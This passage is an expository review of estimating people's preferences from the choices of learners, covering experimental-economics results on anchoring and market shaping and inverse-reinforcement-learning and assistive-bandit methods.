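| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| Quantal response | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Standard equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

The four behavioural methods came within 3 points of the true value more often than quantal regret but also made more large errors. The logit calculation suggests why, since it divides by how often the opponent made the relevant move. If he made it only 10% of the time, an error of half a point in the gap becomes 5 points in the estimate. In such cases quantal regret falls back on the middle of the range, which is rarely exactly right but also rarely very wrong.

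Quantal regret's lead in root mean square error was statistically significant only against impulse balance. The comparison also slightly favours three of the behavioural methods, because Noti took λ and the sample sizes from earlier work that had fitted them to these same games with all the payoffs known. A researcher who did not know a payoff would have to get these values from somewhere else.

### A learning model that didn't win

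None of these methods tracks a player's learning from round to round. *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?* (Bajari and Hortacsu, 2003) includes one that does. The data came from an experiment in which 18 business students in Houston bid in first-price auctions. The experimenters drew a new value between $0 and $30 for each student in every auction, and the winner received her value minus her bid. Students submitted one bid in case there were three bidders and another in case there were six. Everyone's bids and values were then posted on a blackboard.

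The standard model infers a bidder's value from the bids she faces:

v = b + G(b) / ((N − 1)·g(b))

where b is her bid, N is the number of bidders, G(b) is the share of bids below b, and g(b) measures how densely bids cluster around b. If bids are spread evenly from $0 to $20, then G(b)/g(b) equals b, so with three bidders a bid of $12 implies a value of $18. The formula assumes that bidders know this distribution. In the learning model, they estimate it from the bids they have already seen on the blackboard, and the researcher reconstructs what each of them knew at the time. The other two models were equilibrium with risk-averse bidders and quantal-response equilibrium.

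The learning model's estimates were too low with three bidders and too high with six. A taste for winning can't explain this pattern, because it would have raised the estimates in both cases. Bajari and Hortacsu point out that the blackboard looked quite different from one group to the next, especially since each student saw only her own group's history. Under the model, these differences should have strongly influenced bids. The students didn't bid that way, so differences in what they had seen showed up in the estimates as differences in what they valued.

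The learning model also corrected only one assumption. It let beliefs be wrong, but it still assumed that utility equals money and that everyone facing the same history would bid alike. One student bid as though every item was worth 23% more to him than it was. The two most successful models with three bidders both allowed for differences between people. When the equilibrium model treated all bidders as identical, the largest gap between the estimated and true distributions of values was 18 percentage points. It fell to 4 points when each bidder could have her own pattern of bidding. With six bidders, the same change raised the gap from 5 points to 8.

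We can conclude little about learning models in general from this result, because Bajari and Hortacsu tested only one simple rule, a form of belief learning in which players never forget and never make mistakes. That rule performed reasonably well overall, and quantal-response equilibrium came last. With six bidders, a student with a very low value has almost no chance of winning whatever she bids, so the logit formula predicts that she will choose among low bids nearly at random. But students in this position bid close to their values.

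Bajari and Hortaçsu recommend different models in the two versions of their study. In the 2003 version, they preferred the model in which bidders differ but are not risk averse. The risk-aversion model did about as well, but its estimates of risk aversion were implausible in two of the three groups, and they had to substitute a typical figure from earlier experiments. In the published version, *Are structural estimates of auction models reasonable?* (2005), they conclude that the risk-aversion model gives reasonable estimates. If that success also depends on a figure from earlier experiments, it may be hard to repeat where no such figure exists.

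### Predicting choices and recovering values

A model can fit choices perfectly and still estimate the wrong payoff. In Game 1, the row player chose Up 11% of the time. This is consistent with equilibrium if the payoff is 13.7, which makes Up and Down equally good. The logit model predicts exactly 11% if the payoff is 10.8. We can tell that the logit estimate is closer only because the true payoff, 10, was known.

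Across all twelve games, the four behavioural theories predict play about equally well, but Noti found that the two sampling theories recovered payoffs significantly better than impulse balance did. The regret methods don't predict individual choices at all, yet one of them had the lowest root mean square error. Conversely, a model that copies past choices, as Yechiam and Ert's fading rule partly did, can predict well even if it captures little about people's preferences.

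Better prediction can help recover true values when it comes from a better account of how people respond to payoffs. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2022), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, studied games that people saw only once, so learning from experience played no part. Participants saw ordinary payoffs. The researchers afterwards rewrote these as a number of units of some good, each worth v, plus a payment, and tried to recover v. The same model was best at predicting choices and at recovering v, and standard equilibrium was worst at both.

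Most of the improvement came from people who don't think about their opponents. Economists usually assume that such people choose at random, which would mean their choices carry no information about v. Chui and colleagues instead modeled them as following simple rules, such as taking the action with the highest possible payoff or the one with the best worst case. These rules depend on a person's own payoffs, so her choices can still help to show what she values.

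## Whether there is a stable preference to recover

All the estimators so far assume that a person's utility stays the same while her behaviour changes. In the auctions with assigned values, the experimenters largely made this true by paying each bidder a fixed amount per click, but nobody sets what a bottle of wine is worth to a person. If she works that out only as she chooses, a researcher who fits one utility function to all her choices may be estimating something that didn't exist when she began.

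### Discovered preferences

The economist Charles Plott gave the best-known defence of the assumption in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). His discovered preference hypothesis holds that people have consistent preferences but need practice and feedback before they can act on them, so their early choices contain errors and their later ones come closer to what they wanted all along. Plott had already accepted, in *Rational Choice in Experimental Markets*, that direct tests can reject the theory of rational behaviour, and that economists keep it because no alternative accomplishes as much. Braga and Starmer (2005) explain in *Preference Anomalies, Preference Elicitation and the Discovered Preference Hypothesis* how his later idea reconciles the theory with the odd results, which can be treated as errors in what people state while their underlying preferences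 remain standard.

The best evidence for the hypothesis concerns buying and selling. People usually demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, but the gap tends to shrink when they trade repeatedly. Experienced traders might have differed from other people to begin with, so List ran a field experiment that gave people trading experience. He found, in *Does Market Experience Eliminate Market Anomalies?*, that market experience alone can eliminate the gap.

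### Constructed preferences

Many psychologists think that people construct a preference when asked for one. Slovic and Lichtenstein reported evidence for this in 1968. They offered people a bet with a good chance of a small prize and another with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the first bet but put a higher price on the second. If both answers came from a single preference, they would agree. According to Hoeffler and Ariely's *Constructing Stable Preferences* (1999), most researchers hold a middle position, that people construct preferences when they are new to something.

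Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested how arbitrary preferences can be in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003). They showed 55 business students six products and asked whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their Social Security number. The students then stated the most they would pay for each product, knowing they might really have to buy it.

| Average stated price | Lowest fifth of social security numbers | Highest fifth |
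|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 |

Students with high numbers offered about three times as much as students with low numbers. Yet both groups offered roughly twice as much for the keyboard as for the trackball, and about 35% more for the rare wine than for the average one. A researcher who saw only one group's offers would find sensible, orderly preferences. Ariely and colleagues call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

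The students may not have known much about keyboards, so the next experiment used something that people could sample fully in advance. All 132 participants heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream. One group then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, another considered 50 cents, and a third skipped the question. Everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for each of nine more sounds, and heard some of them for real money. The 10-cent group asked for 40 cents on average and the 50-cent group for 60. Everyone wanted more for longer sounds, and the gap between the groups did not close over the nine trials.

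Trading didn't eliminate the gap between the two conditions either. Groups of six to eight people bid against each other to hear the sounds, after a starting question of either 10 cents or $1. Bids converged within each group but not between the conditions, where the average payments per sound were 8 cents and 59 cents.

Ariely and colleagues think that a person's first answer is partly arbitrary and that she makes her later answers fit it. They tested this by playing 44 people three different sounds. Before each sound, they asked about a specific payment for listening, which was 10 cents, then 50, then 90 for some people and the reverse for the others. By the third sound everyone had seen the same three numbers, but those who had started at 90 cents still asked for 63 cents, while the others asked for 45. Someone who treated the numbers as information would have no reason to give the first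 one more weight.

Defenders of stable preferences can argue that the noise was equally unpleasant to everyone and only its price was arbitrary. When students in another version ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus, the starting number had no detectable effect on the ranking. It also didn't significantly affect whether people preferred the noise to having a finger squeezed in a vise, though 44 people are too few to rule out a moderate effect. But in the last experiment, the starting number affected a choice that didn't involve money. People chose between listening to the noise and drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade. They would put up with 82 seconds of noise to avoid the drink if the starting question had mentioned one minute, and 162 seconds if it had mentioned three.

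*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (2005), a later paper by the same three researchers, reports that people sometimes have no settled sense of whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. This is a particular problem for learning models. In EWA, the boundary between good and bad is the zero point of utility, and Xie's method estimates one zero point for the whole session.

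### Discovery or drift towards the price

If a person's stated values settle in a market, she may have discovered her preferences or copied the price. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth £4 to a seller, but she asks for £6 and the market price turns out to be £5. She keeps the ticket and misses a gain of £1. She will lower her price if she learns from this mistake, but she would also lower it if she had no firm idea of the ticket's value and took the market price as a hint.

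Loomes, Starmer and Sugden set out to separate these explanations in *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), and named the second one shaping. Tufano (2008), in *Are ‘True’ Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, writes a simple version of it as

bᵢ(t) = bᵢ(t − 1) + θ(p(t − 1) − bᵢ(t − 1))

where bᵢ is person i's bid, p is the market price, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the distance she moves. With θ at 0.5, the seller would ask for £5.50 next. Under the discovery explanation she would head for £4, whatever the price.

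In the 2003 experiment, the gap between buying and selling values shrank with repetition, but there was also direct evidence of shaping, which can close the gap by itself. In *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (2007), Loomes, Starmer and Sugden point to earlier ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. Buying and selling values moved together when the second-best offer set the price, but moved apart when the ninth-best offer did. The second-best offer was higher than most buyers' bids and lower than most sellers' demands. Discovery of a true value shouldn't depend on which offer sets the price. In their own experiment, which controlled for shaping, the gap still shrank, but the inconsistency that Slovic and Lichtenstein had found did not. So practice seems to remove some errors, but not all the departures from standard theory.

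In another test, Tufano randomly assigned 200 people to 32 separate markets, where they bid for payment to drink 60 ml of vinegar mixed with Lucozade. If people were discovering their tastes, the markets should have stayed about equally far apart. In the first round, the market a person was in accounted for 17% of the variation in bids, about what chance would produce. By the sixth round, it accounted for 57%. Yet starting numbers like those in the scream experiments had no significant effect, perhaps because people answered a list of yes-or-no questions instead of naming a figure. How arbitrary a preference looks probably depends a good deal on how the researcher asks about it.

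*Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones* reports little drift towards past prices but a strong tendency to bid less after a bad outcome. A person with fixed utility who learns by reinforcing choices might behave this way. But the discovered preference hypothesis does not easily explain the paper's other finding, that a little market exposure removed the usual inconsistency between choices and prices and further exposure produced the opposite inconsistency.

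### Switching off the penalty for mistakes

In *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) found a way to observe how a market shapes preferences separately from how people learn from mistakes. They gave some people a ticket with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, worth £3.40 on average. Other people in the same market held much better tickets, so the price always fell between £7 and £9. Nearly everyone with the poor ticket could sell at a large profit round after round, even if they asked for too much, so they had almost no costly mistakes to learn from.

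Their average asking price nevertheless rose from £4.64 to £5.67 over eight rounds. In a comparison group where everyone held the poor ticket, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83. The researchers then moved the first group into markets where everyone held the poor ticket, so that asking for too much could lose them a sale. Their average asking price dropped to £5.35 before they had seen any new prices, and to £4.60 after eight rounds. This reduced the difference from the comparison group from £1.84 to £0.77.

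This evidence partly supports the discovery view. People lowered their prices as soon as they joined a new market, as if they sensed that £5.67 was too high, and lowered them further once a mistake could lose them a sale. Supporters of discovery can also object that nobody played out a ticket until the session ended, so participants practised trading without experiencing what they were trading. But people in the noise and vinegar experiments did experience the results, and their values still depended on the group they were in.

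Isoni and colleagues suggest that preferences exist beforehand but are imprecise. Suppose the seller knows only that her ticket is worth somewhere between £3.50 and £5. If she misses a sale at £6, she knows she made a mistake and will ask for less. If she misses one at £4.50, she can't be sure that she lost anything, so she has no clear reason to settle on a particular price. An estimator could then recover the range, but her position within it would depend on the prices she happened to see.

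A stable utility function might still explain the drift if it includes the price she expects. She may dislike selling for less than the going rate, whatever the ticket is worth to her. Isoni and colleagues note that this would fit their finding that high prices raised values more than low prices lowered them. If so, her choices in one market would be a poor guide to what she would accept in another.

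### Tastes that people never discover

Even someone with stable tastes may stop learning before she knows them all. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) tested this in *Preference Discovery* with 646 online participants, who spent a budget on bread and ten imaginary fruits. Bread always earned 65 points a unit. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants saw only a rough guess until they had bought one unit.

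Among those who played 20 rounds, only half tried everything, and 58% found all the fruits that were better than bread. Yet 75% chose nothing new in the last five rounds. Their choices had become stable before they had learned all their tastes. People try what looks good, so they had corrected their overestimates but not their underestimates. In the last round, players undervalued the fruits they had never tried by 15 points on average.

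Players lost little, since they were earning 95% of the possible points by then. The experiment can't show whether people have real tastes to discover, because the researchers assigned the tastes and the software revealed each one after a single purchase. But it does show how a researcher could mistake a player's preference. If a fruit is worth 75 and the player guesses 55, she may buy bread every time. An economist would conclude that she prefers bread, and watching her for longer would only strengthen that conclusion.

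*A Theory of Preference Discovery* (2025), by the same three economists, shows that people will never learn some of their tastes, because trying something new means giving up something else. Their choices eventually stabilise, but may not match their true preferences. Incomplete learning is more likely for people who are poor, impatient or averse to risk, so a researcher who treats settled choices as true preferences may misjudge these groups more than others.

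### Telling the three kinds of change apart

A person's choices may change because she learns how the task works, learns what she enjoys, or comes to want something else. Braga and Starmer call the first institutional learning and the second value learning.

| What changes | Choices that would reveal it | Whether EWA can represent it |
|---|---|---|
| Her understanding of the task | She also makes mistakes with items whose value the experimenter has assigned, and a better explanation reduces them | Yes, if she learns gradually |
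| Her knowledge of what she enjoys | She chooses differently after trying an outcome, and follows that outcome if it moves to another action | Partly, if δ is 0 |
| What she wants | She chooses differently although she understands the task and has already tried every outcome | No, because utility is fixed |

EWA can represent some learning about tastes because a player with a δ of 0 only needs to know how much she enjoyed what she received. With a higher δ, the equations also credit the action she didn't choose with the utility of its outcome, even if she has never tried it. Standard EWA also attaches what she has learned to actions rather than outcomes. If an experimenter swapped the outcomes of two buttons and told her so, someone who had learned her tastes would switch buttons at once, but an EWA player would have to learn again.

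EWA gives her no reason to try something for the sake of information, either. Cooke (2017), in *Preference discovery and experimentation*, models a person who does this, and proves that choices between pairs can identify what she expects to learn. Each pair combines something to consume now with a menu to choose from later. If she will eat an unpromising fruit today only when tomorrow's menu includes it, she is probably trying to find out whether she likes it. (AI researchers study a similar problem in models of people who learn their own rewards.)

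A change in what someone wants is the hardest of the three to establish. An experimenter can let people sample every outcome, explain the task fully, and then show randomly chosen groups different, irrelevant prices. The groups should start with the same preferences on average, so a lasting difference between them would be hard to explain as people discovering preferences they already had. The scream experiments come closest to this design.

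If researchers ignore such a change, it will distort their estimates of the learning parameters. In the earlier example of Xie's method, the difference between two groups' attraction gaps shrank from 0.8 to 0.72 over one round, which gave a φ of 0.9. That calculation works only if the round is worth the same to both groups. If one group's history has led it to value the payoff 0.05 more, the difference will be 0.77 and the estimate of φ will rise to 0.96, so the researcher will mistake a change in taste for a longer memory.

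Letting utility change in the model is also risky, because if utility can take any value in any round, the model can fit any sequence of choices and the data no longer identify φ or δ. A researcher needs a specific account of what changes utility, such as Tufano's formula, and prices that vary for reasons unrelated to the people in the experiment.

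## What an observer can infer from watching someone learn

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is AI researchers' version of the estimation problem in the earlier sections. An observer, usually a computer program, watches someone act and tries to infer her reward function, the AI literature's name for the utility she pursues. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell gave two reasons in 2000 for doing this. It could help explain how people and animals learn, and it could give a machine a goal that makes it behave successfully in the same setting.

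Most IRL methods assume that the person already acts almost optimally. The usual model applies the logit formula to the true long-run value of each action, with λ (which AI papers often call β) measuring her rationality. In this model, she makes mistakes at the same rate from start to finish.

Some methods allow for poor performance but not for learning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses several imperfect demonstrators and a stated limit on how far each falls short of the best possible result. The method keeps only the reward functions consistent with every limit, much as a given level of regret left a range of possible click values in the Bing auctions. The demonstrators don't improve, and the method requires the limits in advance.

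Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) point out in *Learning from a Learner* that infinitely many reward functions explain even a perfect expert's behaviour, including one that gives every outcome zero reward, so that no action is a mistake. Someone who always takes the best option never shows how much worse the others are, but a learner's mistakes might. When Russell introduced the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour to AI researchers in 1998, he asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning".

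Several groups have since tried to answer that question. Nisan and Noti tested their method on human bidders who were learning, but the studies in this section used only computer programs or mathematical assumptions about learners.

### Helping a player who is still learning

A multi-armed bandit is a set of options, like a row of slot machines, that each pay out at random. The player sees only what her chosen option paid, so she can learn from forgone payoffs only by guessing them. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) defines two problems for an observer watching her. In the inverse bandit problem, the observer sees which options she chooses, but not what they pay, and tries to infer the payoffs. In the assistive bandit problem, she asks for an option, the observer, a robot, decides which one to play, and only she sees the payoff.

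If the person already knows which option is best and only occasionally asks for another by mistake, the robot can help her simply by playing the option she has asked for most often. Its expected total loss then stays below a fixed limit, however long they play.

The same policy can fail badly if she is learning. Suppose one playlist always gives her 5 units of enjoyment, and she knows it. A new one gives her 10 units on 60% of days and nothing on the rest, an average of 6. She tries the new one on the first day and has a 40% chance of getting nothing. If that happens, she asks for the old playlist on the second day, because she always asks for the one with the better average so far. The robot plays it, assuming it breaks ties in favour of her latest request. She learns nothing more about the new playlist, so she keeps asking for the old one and permanently loses an average of 1 unit a day.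 Chan and colleagues prove that this kind of lock-in can happen when a robot copies the most frequent choice of a greedy learner.

A robot designed to expect that she is still learning can avoid the trap by trying every option from time to time, but less and less often, and otherwise following her most common request. If she asks most often for the option with the best average so far, the average loss per round falls to zero.

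A player who does badly alone may be the easiest to help. Suppose every option pays either 1 or 0. A win-stay-lose-shift player repeats an option that has just paid and otherwise switches to another at random. In EWA terms, she learns by choice reinforcement with a φ of 0 and a very high λ, and the zero point of her utility lies between the two payoffs. If there are two options, one paying 80% of the time and the other 40%, she leaves the first after 20% of plays and the second after 60%. She therefore spends a quarter of her time on the worse option, however long she plays.

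The player's next request always reveals the last payoff. Suppose the robot has just played the second option. If she asks for it again, it paid 1, and if she asks for the other, it paid 0. The robot then knows as much as if it had seen the payoffs, so it can treat her requests only as reports of payoffs and follow the best strategy known for bandits. In simulations with four options and 50 rounds, the pair earned 3.5 less than the best option would have paid, while the best unaided player earned 3.2 less. This only works if the robot can overrule her. A real person might also stop playing this way once she noticed that her requests had no effect on what she got.

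Chan and colleagues also trained robots on correct and incorrect assumptions about the player. The table shows how much each robot changed her total payoff over 50 rounds. Choosing the best option in every round would give her a total of about 40 on average.

| Simulated player | Robot knows how she learns | Robot assumes she already knows the best option |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option so far 90% of the time, otherwise chooses at random | +2.1 | −4.0 |
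| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Chooses each option with the probability that it is best, given her experience | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favours options she is unsure about, with some noise | +2.4 | +1.3 |

Ignoring learning did harm in three of the four cases. The exception is the last player, which other researchers had proposed as a model of how people play bandits, so the harm to real people might be smaller than the first three rows suggest. Assuming the wrong kind of learning could also do harm. The robot trained to help the first player helped all four, but every robot trained for a different player harmed the first.

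In *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings*, Koller, Patten and Vincze (2021) simulated a risk-averse player and a robot that was given her exact level of risk aversion. When the riskier option paid more, she earned 82 alone and 84 with the robot, a gain that just missed statistical significance. When the safer option paid more, the robot's help reduced her earnings from 161 to 159. Koller and colleagues treat risk aversion as a bias for the robot to remove. But if it is part of her utility, the robot could make her worse off even while raising her earnings.

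### How reactions reveal preferences

Giles and Chan (2020) found in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* that an observer can sometimes infer more from a learner than from an expert. In their simplest example, a person chooses between action A, which usually leads to an apple, and action B, which usually leads to a banana, but with probability ε the fruits are swapped. The observer sees the action and the fruit, and wants to know which fruit the person prefers.

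Suppose the fruit she prefers is worth 1, the other is worth −1, and λ is 2. An expert knows the probabilities and chooses accordingly. If ε is 0, she takes the action that leads to her preferred fruit 98% of the time, so a single choice shifts the observer's odds by a factor of 55. If ε is 0.5, each action leads to an apple half the time, so she has no reason to favour either action and the observer learns nothing about her preference from her choices.

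A learner doesn't know what the actions do, so her first choice reveals nothing about her preferences. Suppose she takes A and gets an apple. If she likes apples, her estimate for A rises to 1 and she repeats A with probability 88%. If she prefers bananas, her estimate falls to −1 and she repeats A with probability 12%. Her second choice therefore shifts the observer's odds on which fruit she prefers by a factor of about 7, whatever ε is. When the actions make little difference to the outcome, the observer learns more from how a learner reacts to the fruit than from an expert's choices.

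This calculation also depends on the zero point of utility. If the fruit she likes less is worth 0 instead of −1, getting it leaves her estimate for A at zero, and she repeats A half the time. A repeat then shifts the odds towards apples by less than 2 to 1.

For longer tasks, Giles and Chan use an updating algorithm that follows the learner from one attempt to the next:

1. Give every candidate reward function a prior probability and its own simulated learner.
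2. For the next attempt, calculate how likely each simulated learner was to act as the person did, and multiply the candidate's probability by the result.
3. Work out what rewards the person would have received under each candidate, and let its simulated learner learn from them.
4. Repeat for every attempt, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

Economists do much the same when they run EWA through a subject's history to calculate a likelihood, but Giles and Chan take the learning parameters as known and search only over rewards.

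The researchers tested the algorithm on simulated learners that moved around a slippery five-by-five grid. Two squares carried rewards between 0 and 4, which gave 25 possible reward functions, each with a prior probability of 4%. After 181 attempts, an observer who wrongly assumed that the learner's policy was fixed gave the true reward function a probability barely above 4%. An observer who wrongly assumed that an expert was still learning did about as badly. When the observer ignored learning, the first attempts misled it most, and its inferences improved as the learner's policy settled. This supports the common approach of letting people practise before recording what they do.

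A roughly right model of learning was usually good enough. Giles and Chan varied a parameter that controls how far the learner credits an action with everything that follows it. When its true value was 0.5, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20%. This is five times the prior, but it can still leave most of the probability on wrong reward functions. The test was also fairly mild, because the observers knew λ, the learner's starting estimates and the general form of the learning rule.

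In another test, Giles and Chan chose four reward functions that would all make an expert behave the same way. Observers of an expert could not tell which was true, but observers of a learner with a λ of 5 became almost certain after 500 attempts. As in Xie's result about the zero of utility, a shift that makes no difference to an expert can change how a learner reacts to her first results. To tell the four reward functions apart, the observer must know the learner's initial estimates.

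### Using the direction of improvement

Jacq and colleagues compare stages of the learner's behaviour, rather than her reactions to each outcome, and look for a reward function that would make each stage an improvement on the one before. In their illustration, Bob watches Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob doesn't know the rules and can't understand what they say, but he may be able to work out the aim of the game from how Alice's play changes, and eventually beat them both.

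In the model, Alice works out how well each action would turn out if she carried on as she is. She then adopts new choice probabilities:

new probability of action a ∝ exp(Q(a)/α)

where Q(a) is the value of the action under her old behaviour, and α plays the part of 1/λ. If α is 1 and the game lasts one move, new probabilities of 73% and 27% mean that the first action is worth about 1 more than the second. In a longer game, Q also includes what she expects to gain later, so the observer needs her old behaviour as well, to separate that from the immediate reward. Jacq and colleagues prove that two successive stages are enough if the observer knows both exactly, along with α, how much she discounts the future and how actions lead to new situations. The answer is unique except for bonuses that she gains on entering a situation and gives back on leaving it, which don't change the best way to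 play.

In a small grid task, the learner scored −19.7 and then 0.7 in the two stages that the observer saw. A program trained on the rewards the observer inferred scored 5.7, the best possible. When observers saw only samples of behaviour, they outperformed three of four kinds of learner but did slightly worse than the fourth. In three of four tasks with simulated robots, the observer improved on the learner's first attempts by 40% to 54% more than the learner did. In the fourth, which used a hopping robot, the observer ended up well below the learner's starting point. Jacq and colleagues suspect that the learner fell over so often in its early attempts that the observer mistook falling for a goal.

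These scores show that the inferred rewards usually lead to good performance, but they are weaker evidence that those rewards are the true ones. The method also relies on the learner getting better. A person who gives up on Top after three unlucky rounds may be getting worse, and an observer who mistook this for improvement would conclude that Top was the worse action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) has the same aim and looks for the reward function that explains each update of the learner's policy.

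### How long she keeps trying a worse option

In a bandit, the time it takes a player to give up on an option can show how bad it is. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, work this out for players who follow standard algorithms. One algorithm tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average falls clearly behind the best. "Clearly" means by more than a margin that shrinks as evidence accumulates:

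margin = 2√(2 ln T / n)

where T is the number of rounds she will play and n is how often she has tried each remaining option. With 10,000 rounds, the margin is 0.86 after 100 tries and 0.43 after 400. An observer who sees her drop an option after 400 tries can therefore estimate that it pays about 0.43 less than the best one, without seeing a single payoff. An observer who doesn't know the exact margin can still tell that one option is twice as far behind as another.

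Guo and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. The error in an option's estimated payoff can't shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is now the expected number of times the player chooses it. Even an observer who saw the payoffs would face this limit. With two options, the faster a player settles on the better one, the harder it is to estimate the payoff of the worse one, because the player chooses it less often.

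An observer can learn about a player's preferences from the rounds she spends on worse options only if those choices depend on the payoffs. A player might choose at random for a fixed number of rounds and then commit to whichever option did best. Her regret per round can be very low over a long game, but the observer sees only random choices followed by one choice repeated. The random phase would look the same whether the better option paid slightly more or far more.

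Guo and colleagues tested their estimators on simulated bandits and on simulated experiments based on real battery and gene data. They left to future work the case of players who choose partly at random, as people do. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) study that case in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, but they estimate a different quantity. They try to recover how much better the player currently thinks one option is than another, because her choices depend on that belief whether or not it is true. If she undervalues a fruit she has never tried, as players did in the experiment with bread and fruit, the observer will recover her mistaken belief rather than how much she would actually like the fruit.

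In their model, she is more likely to choose an option when she rates it highly or is unsure about it. The observer calculates how unsure she is from how often she has tried each option, then works back from her choice probabilities to her beliefs. This gets harder as she explores less. Suppose she is equally unsure about two options, and the observer measures the gap between her ratings in units of that uncertainty. In the version of the model based on the normal distribution, a 70% chance of choosing the first implies a gap of 1.05, and 70.9% implies 1.10. But 99% implies 4.7 and 99.9% implies 6.2, so an equally small error in the probability changes the estimated gap about 30 times as much. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which she is still exploring. The observer also needs a good estimate of her choice probabilities in each round, which would be hard to get from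 a person who makes one choice per round and then learns from it.

Researchers who fit learning models to behavioural data seem to have had little contact with this work. *Fitting Reinforcement Learning Model to Behavioral Data under Bandits* (2025) names only one earlier work that directly considers the inverse bandit problem, and it is not the one by Chan and colleagues or the one by Guo and colleagues.

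### The best action and the size of rewards

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer without knowing the learning rule. Their example is a service that recommends films to someone who is still finding out what she likes. The observer sees only her choices and produces a new estimate of her rewards in every round.

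They consider two kinds of learner. A no-regret learner may use any rule, as long as her average regret per round falls to zero. The other kind makes logit choices based on her current estimates of the rewards. These estimates approach the truth in the sense that their largest error, added up over T rounds, grows more slowly than T. Her λ stays fixed, so she keeps making mistakes even when she knows the rewards.

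They also use three measures of the observer's error. The first is how much someone would lose by taking the action that the observer's estimate ranks highest. The second is the KL divergence between the logit choice probabilities under the estimated and true rewards. The third is the largest error in any single reward. An observer succeeds if the total error grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average error approaches zero.

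| Measure of error | No-regret learner | Learner converging to logit choice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from acting on the estimate | Success proved | Success conjectured |
| Difference in choice probabilities | No method can guarantee success | Success conjectured |
| Largest error in any reward | No method can guarantee success | Success proved |

A very simple method works for a no-regret learner. The observer predicts that the learner's last action is worth 1 and every other action is worth 0. Anyone who acts on this prediction copies the learner one round late. Since rewards lie between 0 and 1, they lose at most 1 more in total than she does.

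However, an observer who knows only that the learner has no regret can't count on recovering the sizes of the rewards. Suppose she chooses a thriller every night and never a comedy. She has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and comedies 0, or if both are worth 0.5. Her choices are the same in both cases, so the observer's estimate must be too. The best compromise is 0.75 for thrillers and 0.25 for comedies, which is wrong by 0.25 on each reward however long the observer watches. Some no-regret learners, such as Guo and colleagues' players, do reveal the sizes.

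The second kind of learner keeps choosing comedies now and then, and how often she does so depends on how much worse they are. The observer can therefore use a simple averaging method. It counts how often she has chosen each action since the beginning and inverts the logit formula:

estimated reward of a = (1/λ)(ln pₐ − average of ln p over all actions) + constant

where pₐ is the share of rounds in which she chose a.

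Her early choices distort these shares, but the distortion fades as she makes more choices. Suppose thrillers are really worth 2 more than comedies and λ is 1. For 50 nights she thinks they are equally good and chooses at random. After that she knows the truth and picks thrillers 88% of the time. On average, she picks thrillers on 69% of the first 100 nights, which implies a difference of only 0.8. The estimate would be about 1.83 after 1,000 nights and about 1.98 after 10,000. Dropping the first 50 nights would bring the estimate close to 2 much sooner, just as discarding the first half of each auction improved Nisan and Noti's estimates. But the observer would have to know when she had stopped learning.

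The observer succeeds here only because she never stops making mistakes. Even after she knows the truth, she chooses comedies 12% of the time and loses an average of 0.24 a night, so she isn't a no-regret learner. The observer must also know λ. Otherwise it can't tell whether her mistakes come from a small difference in reward or from carelessness. Averaging also doesn't work for every logit learner. When attractions are running totals, as they can be in EWA, they don't approach the rewards, and averaging could greatly overstate how much better one action is than another.

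The conjectures mainly concern how quickly the errors shrink, at least when she faces the same choice every time. If an estimate is within 0.1 of every true reward, the action it ranks highest is at most 0.2 worse than the best. The result for the largest error therefore already limits the loss from acting on the estimate, and it limits the difference in choice probabilities in a similar way. But the proof counts errors only after she has tried every action, and the limit is very loose if she takes some actions rarely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that there is a better method whose total error in choice probabilities grows no faster than λ√(kT) for k actions. They prove that such a method would also keep the loss from acting on its estimates small. The paper contains no experiments, and its proofs assume that an action gives the same reward every time.

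### Paying the learner

An observer who can change what the actions pay can learn much more from a no-regret learner. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the observer adds payments to the actions and adjusts them as it watches. Suppose someone values tea at 2 more than coffee. The observer can't find this difference by simply raising the payment for coffee until she switches, because she also learns from earlier payments and may go on drinking tea long after coffee has become the better deal.

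Zhang, Chen and colleagues instead have the observer choose payments to minimize the sum of her utility and payment, while she tries to raise it. Whenever she leans towards one drink, the observer shifts payment to the other, until both are equally good for her. Averaged over all the rounds, coffee then pays 2 more than tea, which is exactly how much more utility she gets from tea.

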